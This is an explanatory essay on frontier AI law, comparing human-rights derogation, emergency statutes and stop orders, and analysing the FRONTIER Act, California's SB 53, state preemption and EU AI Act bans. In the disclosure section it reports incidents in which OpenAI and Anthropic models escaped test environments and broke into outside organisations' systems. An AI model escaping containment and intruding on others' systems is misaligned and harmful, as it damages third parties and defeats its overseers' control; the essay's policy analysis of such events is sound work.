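# Whether frontier AI legislation needs emergency powers, and how duties can bind developers without suspending rights

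## What counts as an emergency power?

Frontier AI legislation governs the most capable artificial intelligence models and the companies that train them. Like other safety law, much of it requires companies to assess what they build and report accidents, and forbids certain uses. Legislators disagree about whether it should also let a minister or an agency halt a model immediately, which both sides call an "emergency power".

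The term "emergency power" covers three things that have little in common legally. A state can suspend a right it normally guarantees, which human-rights lawyers call derogation. A government can declare an emergency or invoke national security to use broad powers under a statute written for other dangers. An agency can also issue an urgent order against a single product under the ordinary law on that kind of product. For an AI model, this is a stop order, a binding instruction to suspend, restrict or shut down the model. When people confuse these powers, opponents end up fighting a recall power as if it were martial law, and supporters may ask for a declared emergency when they need only a quick recall.

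Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential definition of frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They meant highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They also admitted that the definition was too loose for a statute, and suggested using the amount of computing used in training as a first way to find the relevant models. Laws now usually define a frontier model as one whose training took more than a set number of operations, for example 10^26, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. The heavier duties usually also depend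 on the developer's revenue or spending.

### Derogation: suspending a right

Two treaties set the terms on which a state may suspend rights. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 European states, and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, binds most of the world. Both first require a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation".

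The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the registry's non-binding digest of case law, traces the working definition of a public emergency to *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). The crisis must be exceptional, affect the whole population and threaten the organised life of the community. It must be actual or imminent, although a state need not wait for disaster to strike. The restrictions that the Convention permits in normal times must also be plainly inadequate. Under the Siracusa Principles, a set of standards on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the danger must threaten people's physical integrity, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights.

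The European Court of Human Rights mostly defers to governments on whether an emergency exists. It accepted terrorism in Northern Ireland, the PKK's armed campaign in south-east Turkey, the threat to the United Kingdom after 11 September 2001 and the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016 as emergencies. Few claims have been rejected. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints alongside the Court, rejected the emergency that the Greek colonels claimed after their 1967 coup, and in 2021 the Court held that Armenia had not shown that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan threatened the life of the nation. By this standard, an AI-driven attack that took down a country's power grid and hospitals might well qualify, but merely discovering that users can get round a model's safeguards probably would not.

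Even when an emergency meets the threshold, each measure must also be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The European Court of Human Rights uses a list of factors to assess this. One of the oldest is whether ordinary laws would have met the danger. Others are whether the measures came with safeguards, whether the government kept the need for them under review, and whether control by a court was practicable. The Court applies the standard more strictly as an emergency becomes less intense.

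Declaring an emergency does not relax every statute. In several Turkish cases after 2016, courts had detained people under a provision that required facts giving rise to strong suspicion, and the emergency had left that provision unchanged. The European Court of Human Rights held that there was therefore no derogating measure to rely on, and that detention without such facts went beyond what Article 15 allows. Although these cases concerned detention, the same reasoning should apply to a stop order. An official would still have to find the facts that the legislature required before issuing the order, unless an emergency law expressly changed that requirement.

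In the treaty materials, a major industrial accident is the closest analogue to a dangerous AI model. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), the main official reading of the Covenant's emergency clause, groups such accidents with natural catastrophes and violent mass demonstrations. A state that wants to derogate in these situations must show a threat to the life of the nation and justify each measure separately. The Committee considers the ordinary power to restrict rights such as movement and assembly generally sufficient in these cases, so derogating from those rights would not be justified.

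The Covenant requires a state to proclaim the emergency officially and immediately notify the other states through the UN Secretary-General. The Convention requires the state to tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what measures it has taken and why, and Article 15 does not apply without an official and public notice. The Strasbourg institutions have accepted notice given after twelve days but found delays of three and four months too long.

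Some rights are beyond the reach of derogation altogether. Under the Convention these are:

- the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war
- the prohibition of torture and ill-treatment
- the prohibition of slavery and servitude
- the rule against punishment without law

The Covenant adds freedom of thought, conscience and religion, recognition as a person before the law, and a ban on imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract. Neither list includes free expression or the right to a fair hearing, the rights a developer would probably invoke. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that even during a derogation, a state must provide an effective remedy and respect the fundamental requirements of a fair trial. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), which concerned a worker whose employer dismissed him under an emergency decree, the Strasbourg judges said that such a decree must allow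 courts enough scrutiny to prevent arbitrariness unless its wording clearly excludes judicial review. Turkey's derogation did not excuse its courts for having barely examined the worker's arguments.

The two systems treat duration differently. The Committee calls for measures of "an exceptional and temporary nature", while the European Court has never explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, an article proposing reform, argues that states misuse Article 15 for such entrenched emergencies.

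### Limitation: restricting a right that stays in force

Most of the rights that anyone could raise against an AI law can be restricted to some extent even outside an emergency. Free expression, private life and property are qualified rights, which the state may restrict by ordinary law if it can justify the restriction. *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this kind of restriction, called limitation, from derogation. Five members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, wrote it during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their account, derogation temporarily suspends a guarantee, whereas a limitation leaves the guarantee in place and has to pass a test of legality, legitimate aim and necessity. Lawyers often call this the proportionality test, after its most demanding part.

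An agency might order a developer to withdraw a model that gives users working instructions for making a pathogen. The developer could complain that the order interferes with its property, which the Convention's first protocol protects for companies as well as people.

The first requirement is legality, which means the order must have a basis in a law that the developer could consult beforehand. The Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to Member States* (2024), a text on human rights in crises, calls for laws precise enough to let people adjust their conduct. A statute that permits withdrawal once the agency has found a stated level of danger should meet this requirement, but an instruction that invokes national security without naming a legal provision probably would not, even if the danger is real.

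The government must then name a legitimate aim. The Convention's articles on private life, religion, expression and assembly each list acceptable aims, including the protection of health, and the property guarantee refers more broadly to the general interest. Safety laws rarely fail this test, but a minister's order would fail it if it were issued to retaliate against the company for political reasons.

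Necessity is the most important requirement, and it raises three questions for a court. The first is whether the order reduces the danger at all. If thousands of people already hold copies of the model, withdrawing the company's own service may achieve little. The second is whether a milder measure would work as well. Alivizatos et al. hold that a state with several measures to choose from should take a less radical one, so a filter that reliably blocks questions about pathogens would be preferable to a shutdown. The third is whether the gain justifies the burden. The court weighs the likelihood and scale of the harm against the losses of the developer and everyone who depends on the model, and the length of the order matters a great deal.

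An order that fails any of these steps is unlawful, and a court can set it aside on judicial review. If the order passes them all, it restricts the developer's property but does not suspend any rights.

This matters for urgent cases because the test does not change in a crisis. The Council of Europe draft states this directly for qualified rights, explaining that the Court already takes the context into account. An imminent danger can therefore justify a harsher order than a remote one, even if no one has declared an emergency. The Court first asks whether a measure is justified under the ordinary terms of the right, and turns to Article 15 only if it is not. In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), a Romanian challenged his country's general Covid-19 lockdown under the right to liberty alone. Romania had announced a derogation from freedom of movement, but the Court found the right to liberty inapplicable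 and did not have to examine the derogation.

Whether a state may derogate from a right is a separate question from whether it may limit that right. For example, no state may derogate from freedom of religion under the Covenant, but any state may limit the outward practice of a religion, in an emergency or at any other time, if it meets the Covenant's conditions.

There is still a respectable case for derogating. Alivizatos and colleagues point out that a formal derogation marks measures as exceptional, so that they do not become precedent. If courts instead loosen the ordinary test to approve drastic measures, the looser test may remain after the crisis. But Alivizatos and colleagues also note that a state that does not derogate shows it can handle a crisis without exceptional powers. This second consideration seems weightier for a law that reaches a few companies and their products, since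 a well-drafted order should pass the ordinary test as it stands.

### The United States has no general derogation clause

The US Constitution has no equivalent of Article 15. Its one clause on suspending a right in a crisis, in Article I, concerns habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner makes the government justify the detention before a judge. The clause forbids suspension unless "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it". Suspending habeas corpus would not help a government withdraw an AI model, and no other clause lets it suspend the developer's rights to property, speech or due process.

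American courts instead handle urgent cases under the ordinary rules. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that due process allowed a city to seize and destroy food unfit for eating without first hearing the owner, because the owner could sue afterwards. The United States has also ratified the Covenant, so Article 4 binds it internationally, but a declaration it made on ratifying prevents people from enforcing the treaty's rights directly in American courts.

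### General emergency statutes

A general emergency statute shifts power to the executive and can do so without suspending any right. Alivizatos and colleagues describe a state of emergency as a temporary situation in which the executive has exceptional powers and exceptional rules apply, in response to a fundamental threat to the country. Normal legislation must first have proved insufficient. Parliament should pass the governing law in calm times. Because that law usually covers many kinds of emergency, the declaration or a separate decree should list the powers the government may use in the current one. They also distinguish activating a power, which makes a type of measure available, from applying it to somebody. Both steps must be necessary and proportionate.

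The pandemic showed that declarations of emergency, emergency powers and derogations from rights are only loosely connected. According to Agence Europe's *Venice Commission assesses measures taken by EU Member States*, a study of 28 countries, counting the United Kingdom, found that 14 declared a state of emergency but all 28 took emergency measures. Norway's parliament declined to trigger a state of emergency and instead passed a special law that let the government depart from many other statutes by ordinance. Departing from statutes differs from derogating from human rights, although English uses "derogate" for both.

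The best-known example in the United States is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Other statutes, including those on export control, require a judgment about national security but no declaration of emergency. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* how the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic then withdrew the models for everyone.

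Such laws are attractive because they already exist and cover situations nobody foresaw. Their breadth is also a problem. Their drafters did not decide what evidence should justify halting a model, who should assess that evidence, or when the model may return, so the executive decides all of this alone and in a hurry. Such powers have a mixed record of staying limited in practice.

### Framework statutes and stop orders

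A framework statute sets the main duties, bans, institutions and remedies and leaves the technical detail to later rules. For frontier AI, the legislature might require developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release, name an agency to supervise them, and let a court review the agency's actions. The agency would then write the rules on how to run an assessment and what a report must contain, and revise them as the technology changes. Congress has long regulated dangerous technology. As Perez notes, it required railroads to fit continuous brakes in 1893 so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

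Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier AI that fit this form: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. For compliance, they considered a supervisory authority that could penalise violations, as well as licences for deploying or even developing models.

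A state can impose all of this on a company without suspending a right, because no company has an unconditional right to sell whatever it likes. A licence sets conditions on an activity. A reporting duty makes a company disclose information from its files, and a recall interferes with its property and contracts, but each is a limitation that must pass the test described above. The company keeps its other rights and can challenge the duty in court. Some of these duties will be too vague or too heavy for the danger, and a judge will strike those down as unlawful.

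A stop order is another tool of this kind, and a framework statute can omit it. American state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, and Perez reads them as conferring no power to interrupt a system in operation. The name given to a stop order is a poor guide to whether it is an emergency power. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization uses the term "emergency shutdown", and an American bill of July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. The definition in the Council of Europe draft is a better guide. It reserves "emergency powers" for those that authorities hold under a framework for measures outside the regular legal order. An agency stays within the regular legal order when it finds the facts that a regulatory statute specifies and issues the order that the statute provides for, even if it acts within an hour.

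### One dangerous product, three kinds of power

Under an ordinary product-safety statute, the counterpart of a stop order is an order to withdraw a product. Suppose some of a company's home batteries catch fire. The agency collects the fire reports, finds that the battery poses a serious risk and orders the company to withdraw it. If the risk is grave, the order takes effect immediately and the company argues its case afterwards. A court can ask whether the evidence supported the finding and whether a software update that limits charging would have been enough. The order covers one product from one maker, and it ends when the maker has fixed the fault.

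Suppose the government declares an emergency after a string of fires, and a minister uses a statute meant for disasters and supply crises to ban trade in all batteries of that chemistry. The minister can act quickly against all makers at once, including those the product-safety agency has no evidence against. Makers can still sue because their property rights remain in force, but much of the argument in court will now be about whether the disaster statute covers batteries and whether the declaration was proper. The condition of the batteries may hardly come up.

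A government needs to derogate only if it wants to do something that the rights themselves forbid. For example, it might detain the company's engineers without charge to stop them from leaving the country with the designs. In Europe, it would have to notify the Council of Europe and show that burning batteries threaten the life of the nation and that the detention was strictly required. The product-safety statute would count heavily against it, because an ordinary law could already deal with the danger. An American government would have no general derogation to invoke. It could hold the engineers without answering to a judge only under a valid suspension of habeas corpus, which the Constitution allows only in cases of rebellion or invasion, so battery fires would not qualify.

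The product-safety statute would deserve less trust if it let the agency ban any product, for as long as the agency thought fit, on a finding that the ban served the public interest. The agency could use that power without anyone declaring an emergency, and nothing would require it to stop. Alivizatos and colleagues warn against ordinary laws so flexible that they cover every conceivable crisis measure, because such laws can make an emergency permanent. The Council of Europe draft cautions that using ordinary powers in a crisis does not in itself guarantee against abuse. A stop order is the mildest of the three powers only when its statute states a trigger, limits what the agency may order and for how long, and lets the company challenge the order in court.

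## How can ordinary law bind frontier developers?

Legislators can require a frontier developer to plan for disasters, test its models, open its records to outsiders and report its accidents, without giving any official the power to switch a model off. Most existing frontier AI law consists of duties like these. They apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, and a company that neglects them faces a fine or court action.

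The European Union acted first. Its AI Act has placed extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and laws from its spring session normally take effect the following January. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

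Congress has enacted nothing comparable. The leading proposal is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won the House in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new term begins in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The provisions described here come from the July text.

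### What the duties require

The central duty in the American laws is to publish a safety framework, the company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition and would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duty to comply matters most, because a company that promised outside testing before every release and then skipped the test would be breaking the law. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that departs from its own framework.

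The EU's AI Act has more demanding risk assessment rules than the American texts. A provider must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks it finds. The American texts mostly require a company to describe how it assesses and reduces risk, and then to do what it described. The AI Act also covers more models, because it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

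Under the FRONTIER Act, each transparency report would cover one model. The developer would publish it before or at release, with the model's intended uses, restrictions, and catastrophic-risk assessment results. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details, but would have to send the full version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Knowingly giving a false impression in the report would be a violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

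Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. SB 53 does not require such an audit.

California allows 15 days to report an accident, New York allows 72 hours, and the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The laws also define accidents differently, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

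Registration is the simplest duty. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to file with the Under Secretary a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, and pay a fee. Operating without a current statement would cost the developer $10,000 a day.

Employees often learn of a danger before any authority does. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for handling safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. European whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June 2026 discussion draft preceding the FRONTIER Act contained whistleblower protections, but the bill introduced in July has none. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident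 confidentially, but it wouldn't stop a company from dismissing an engineer who did so. This omission is serious because a company's own reports are unlikely to reveal an accident it is hiding.

### Working out what one company owes

The FRONTIER Act sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. The figures for revenue and AI spending cover the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

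| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

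A developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over 36 months would pass both tests for the large tier but fall far short of both tests for the top tier. It would therefore owe every duty in the first two rows but would not need a licensed verifier. Its framework and first audit would be due one year after the law was enacted or 90 days after the developer first qualified, whichever came later.

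Both tests must be met, so if the same company had earned only $45 million, it would drop to the lowest tier and need no safety framework, however much it had spent. A laboratory that spends billions on research before it sells anything could therefore train a very dangerous model without being required to have one.

California instead applies its heavier duties and its fines only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the company in the example would face neither.

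Suppose the company's engineers find logs at nine on a Monday morning showing that an intruder has copied the model's weights. The bill counts theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody has been harmed. The company must report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that the incident occurred, so its report is due by nine on Thursday morning.

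If the logs also show the intruder using the model to tamper with hospital equipment, lives are at imminent risk, and the company must tell a law-enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours of the discovery, by nine on Tuesday. The wording leaves it unclear whether this report replaces the one due on Thursday, so a careful company would file both.

Suppose instead that nobody's life is at risk and the company sends its report on the Sunday of the following week, ten days late. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation:

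10 days × $1 million = $10 million.

The maximum fine of $10 million would equal half of the company's average yearly revenue of $20 million, but less than 1 percent of what it had spent on AI. A court could impose less. For a company that had just entered the top tier, $10 million would be about 0.2 percent of three years' revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Europe's maximum instead rises with company size, because it is set at 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

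### Who checks the largest companies?

An annual audit checks whether a company followed its plan, so a company with a poor plan can pass. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act therefore also requires a check of whether the plan itself is good enough. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, would continuously examine the company's framework, governance and safeguards and report at least every six months.

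The verifier sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. A redacted version of the report must be public within 30 days. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must file a supplementary report within a week. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may then consider a stop order under section 8.

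The verifier's standard is looser than it first appears, because safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A verifier who simply multiplied probability by damage would accept a one-in-ten chance of a $50 billion disaster from a model worth more than $5 billion to the public. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill itself does not rule it out.

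Another gap is that the company must say how it intends to carry out the verifier's corrections, but section 5 does not plainly require it to carry them out. Unless a catastrophe is imminent, the pressure to comply comes from publicity, the Under Secretary's power to order further assessments, and any minimum requirements the regulations impose.

The verifier may also lack independence, because the company chooses it. Conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government study of the market are meant to reduce this risk, but the licensing rules are probably stronger protection. A verifier loses its licence if models it approved prove to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives it a reason to record every defect it sees. Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on verifiers, because the bill makes them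 immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

### What a judge can order

A court can fine a company that misses a duty, and it can issue an injunction ordering the company to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General could seek both. Any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could do the same, normally after notifying the federal government.

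In the case of the stolen weights, the Attorney General would file a complaint alleging that the report was overdue and ask the judge to order the company to submit it. If the matter could not wait for trial, the Attorney General could request a preliminary injunction. American judges usually grant one only if the government is likely to win, irreparable harm is likely without the order, and the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. A company that still refused would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose mounting fines until it complied.

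An injunction can take a model off the market. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to sell any model that can help with biological weapons until outside testers have tried and failed to extract instructions from it, then releases such a model untested. Because the bill requires the company to follow its framework, a judge could order it to withdraw the model until the tests are done. The judge would need proof that the company broke this duty, but would not have to find that there was an emergency.

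This route has a weakness, because the company writes most of the framework and can change it without permission, although it must publish a justification for any important change within 30 days. A company that expected to fail a test could remove the promise beforehand, provided the new framework still met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The effect of an injunction would therefore depend heavily on how demanding those requirements were.

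California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is already using general law against a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing space and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened an investigation and demanded information by subpoena, an ordinary investigative power. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and broken the state's law against unfair business practices by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The suit came four months after the attack, and Bonta's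 office complained that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions.

### Does disclosure prevent harm?

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for critics who think that laws like SB 53 produce documents without improving safety. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when the attack happened, but the law did not cover it, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) had already criticised SB 53 for trading away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

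California's SB 53 appears not to have covered the attack because nobody was injured when a company's computers were broken into. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act does not have that condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours of learning what had happened.

Reporting an attack early can help prevent the next one. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. When two leading developers have the same weakness, a prompt report from one gives an official a specific problem to ask the other about.

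Disclosure also provides evidence for better rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on this ground in *Trust but Verify*. Legislators who act before they understand a new danger may entrench the wrong rule, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and requires them to disclose enough for the government to check them. Singer and colleagues treat the law as a first step and accept that California still needs stronger evaluation of models and fuller information on serious incidents.

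Industry groups have complained that disclosure rules are burdensome and do little for safety. In 2025 Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association objected to SB 53's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" and its lack of measurable standards, in remarks that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted in *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. He had a point about standards, because if each company chooses its own thresholds, its framework can be lax and still be lawful. But the remedy is more regulation, and the minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would be a start.

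After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 beyond disclosure. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, and stronger protections against models that get round internal controls. These are duties to prevent harm, and a legislature can add them by ordinary amendment. The AI Act already contains a general duty to mitigate. The objection therefore holds only against laws that stop at disclosure. However, no standing duty gives an official the means to halt an attack under way.

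### Could the federal office do the work?

Nearly everything in the FRONTIER Act depends on the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the bill creates that post in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation. The bill authorises no budget or special pay for technical staff, and its only fees cover the cost of registration.

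The earlier draft's frontier title opened with provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for three years and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the Center.

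The new office would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. It would also have to build a confidential reporting system and review every incident report from a developer. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due on 28 August. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the office licensed the first one with capacity. Even if the office issued that licence on the day the rules were due, the duty would not begin until late August 2028. If the office never licensed a verifier, this duty, the strongest in the bill, would never take effect.

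Supporters can reply that the bill requires fewer government resources than a normal regulator would need. Private auditors and verifiers do the detailed inspection at the companies' expense, and state attorneys general can sue with their own lawyers. Congress can also fund the office in a separate appropriations law, as it often does. These replies hold for duties that need little official help, such as publishing a transparency report, but not for licensing verifiers, which only the Under Secretary can do, or for the framework rules, whose quality would depend on the people who wrote them.

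The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

A weak federal office would do more damage if states were also barred from acting. Section 9 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is meant to displace.

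The June draft would have preempted a wider range of state rules on how companies build models than the FRONTIER Act's clause does, but for only three years. The Act's clause has no end date. It does not preempt generally applicable laws, rules for those who use AI systems, laws protecting children or state purchasing rules. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive because it rests on generally applicable law. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, since protecting employees is not among the three subjects the clause lists for preemption.

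Section 9's timing is harder to defend because it has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal framework. If the bill were signed on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework duty that day, and the federal duty might not begin until March 2028. A court could avoid the gap by reading "new" to cover only state obligations created after enactment, but that reading would defeat the sponsors' stated aim.

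Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this argument at a debate in December and stressed the cost to smaller businesses, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The argument has force for AI law in general but much less here, because the heavier duties fall on companies that have spent at least $1 billion. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

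State legislators answer that they acted because Congress had not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, proposed a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and giving whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A broad federal bar on state AI laws would end such efforts even where the federal rule was weaker.

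On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The federal 72-hour reporting deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one, while a state that required reports within 48 hours could keep its rule. Whole statutes are harder to rank, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is "more protective". SB 53 gives developers longer to report incidents than the FRONTIER Act does but protects whistleblowers better, so a court would have to compare the two duty by duty.

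## What may public authorities be forbidden to do with AI, even in a crisis?

Duties on developers do little to control what governments do with AI. A company can test a model thoroughly, publish a safety framework and still sell the police a tool for tracking demonstrators. A legislature that objects to that use has to forbid it directly. Such a ban matters most in a crisis, when officials have the strongest reasons to use these tools and the public is least inclined to object.

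### How a statute binds the state

A ban binds public bodies only if its wording covers them. American courts, for example, usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. The EU's AI Act, however, expressly covers public authorities in its rules for "deployers", those who use an AI system in their work. A police force that uses a forbidden system therefore breaks the law just as a company would, although each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

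Who can lift the ban also matters. An ordinary statute binds ministers and the police, but the parliament that passed it can repeal it, sometimes within days. EU regulations are harder to set aside because they override conflicting national laws, no member state can amend them alone, and a national declaration of emergency does not by itself suspend them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Lithuania could not rely on a declared emergency to deny migrants access to the asylum procedure that EU law guaranteed them.

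The EU can change its own bans by ordinary legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. It did not change the rules on police facial recognition.

### Social scoring and crime prediction

The original Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Three matter most for public authorities. The full wording is in RGPD's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*.

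Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Article 5 forbids it when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A city would break this rule if it scored residents on unpaid fines and neighbours' complaints, then used the scores to ration hospital beds in an epidemic, because fines and complaints have nothing to do with medical need. A tax office that scores tax returns for signs of fraud and audits the most suspicious ones is probably acting lawfully, since it uses the information for the purpose it was collected for.

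The ban on crime prediction covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. After a bombing, the police could not use AI to rank young men as future terrorists using only their nationality, address and age, but they could use it to help officers assess a man whose fingerprints were on the bomb, because the suspicion would already rest on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

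Neither ban has an exception for emergencies. The second is weaker because it covers only assessments based "solely" on profiling. A police force could add an old arrest record to its profiles and claim that its assessments no longer rest on profiling alone, and a court would then have to decide whether the record made any real difference to the scores. The ban also applies to assessments of people, so a system that forecasts which streets will have burglaries generally falls outside it.

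### Live facial recognition and its exceptions

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a database while they are still in view. The AI Act's recitals, as published by the Council of the European Union, describe police use of it in public as particularly intrusive. Such use can affect the private life of a large part of the population and discourage people from attending demonstrations, and the technology can make more errors for some groups than others, depending on age, sex, ethnicity or disability.

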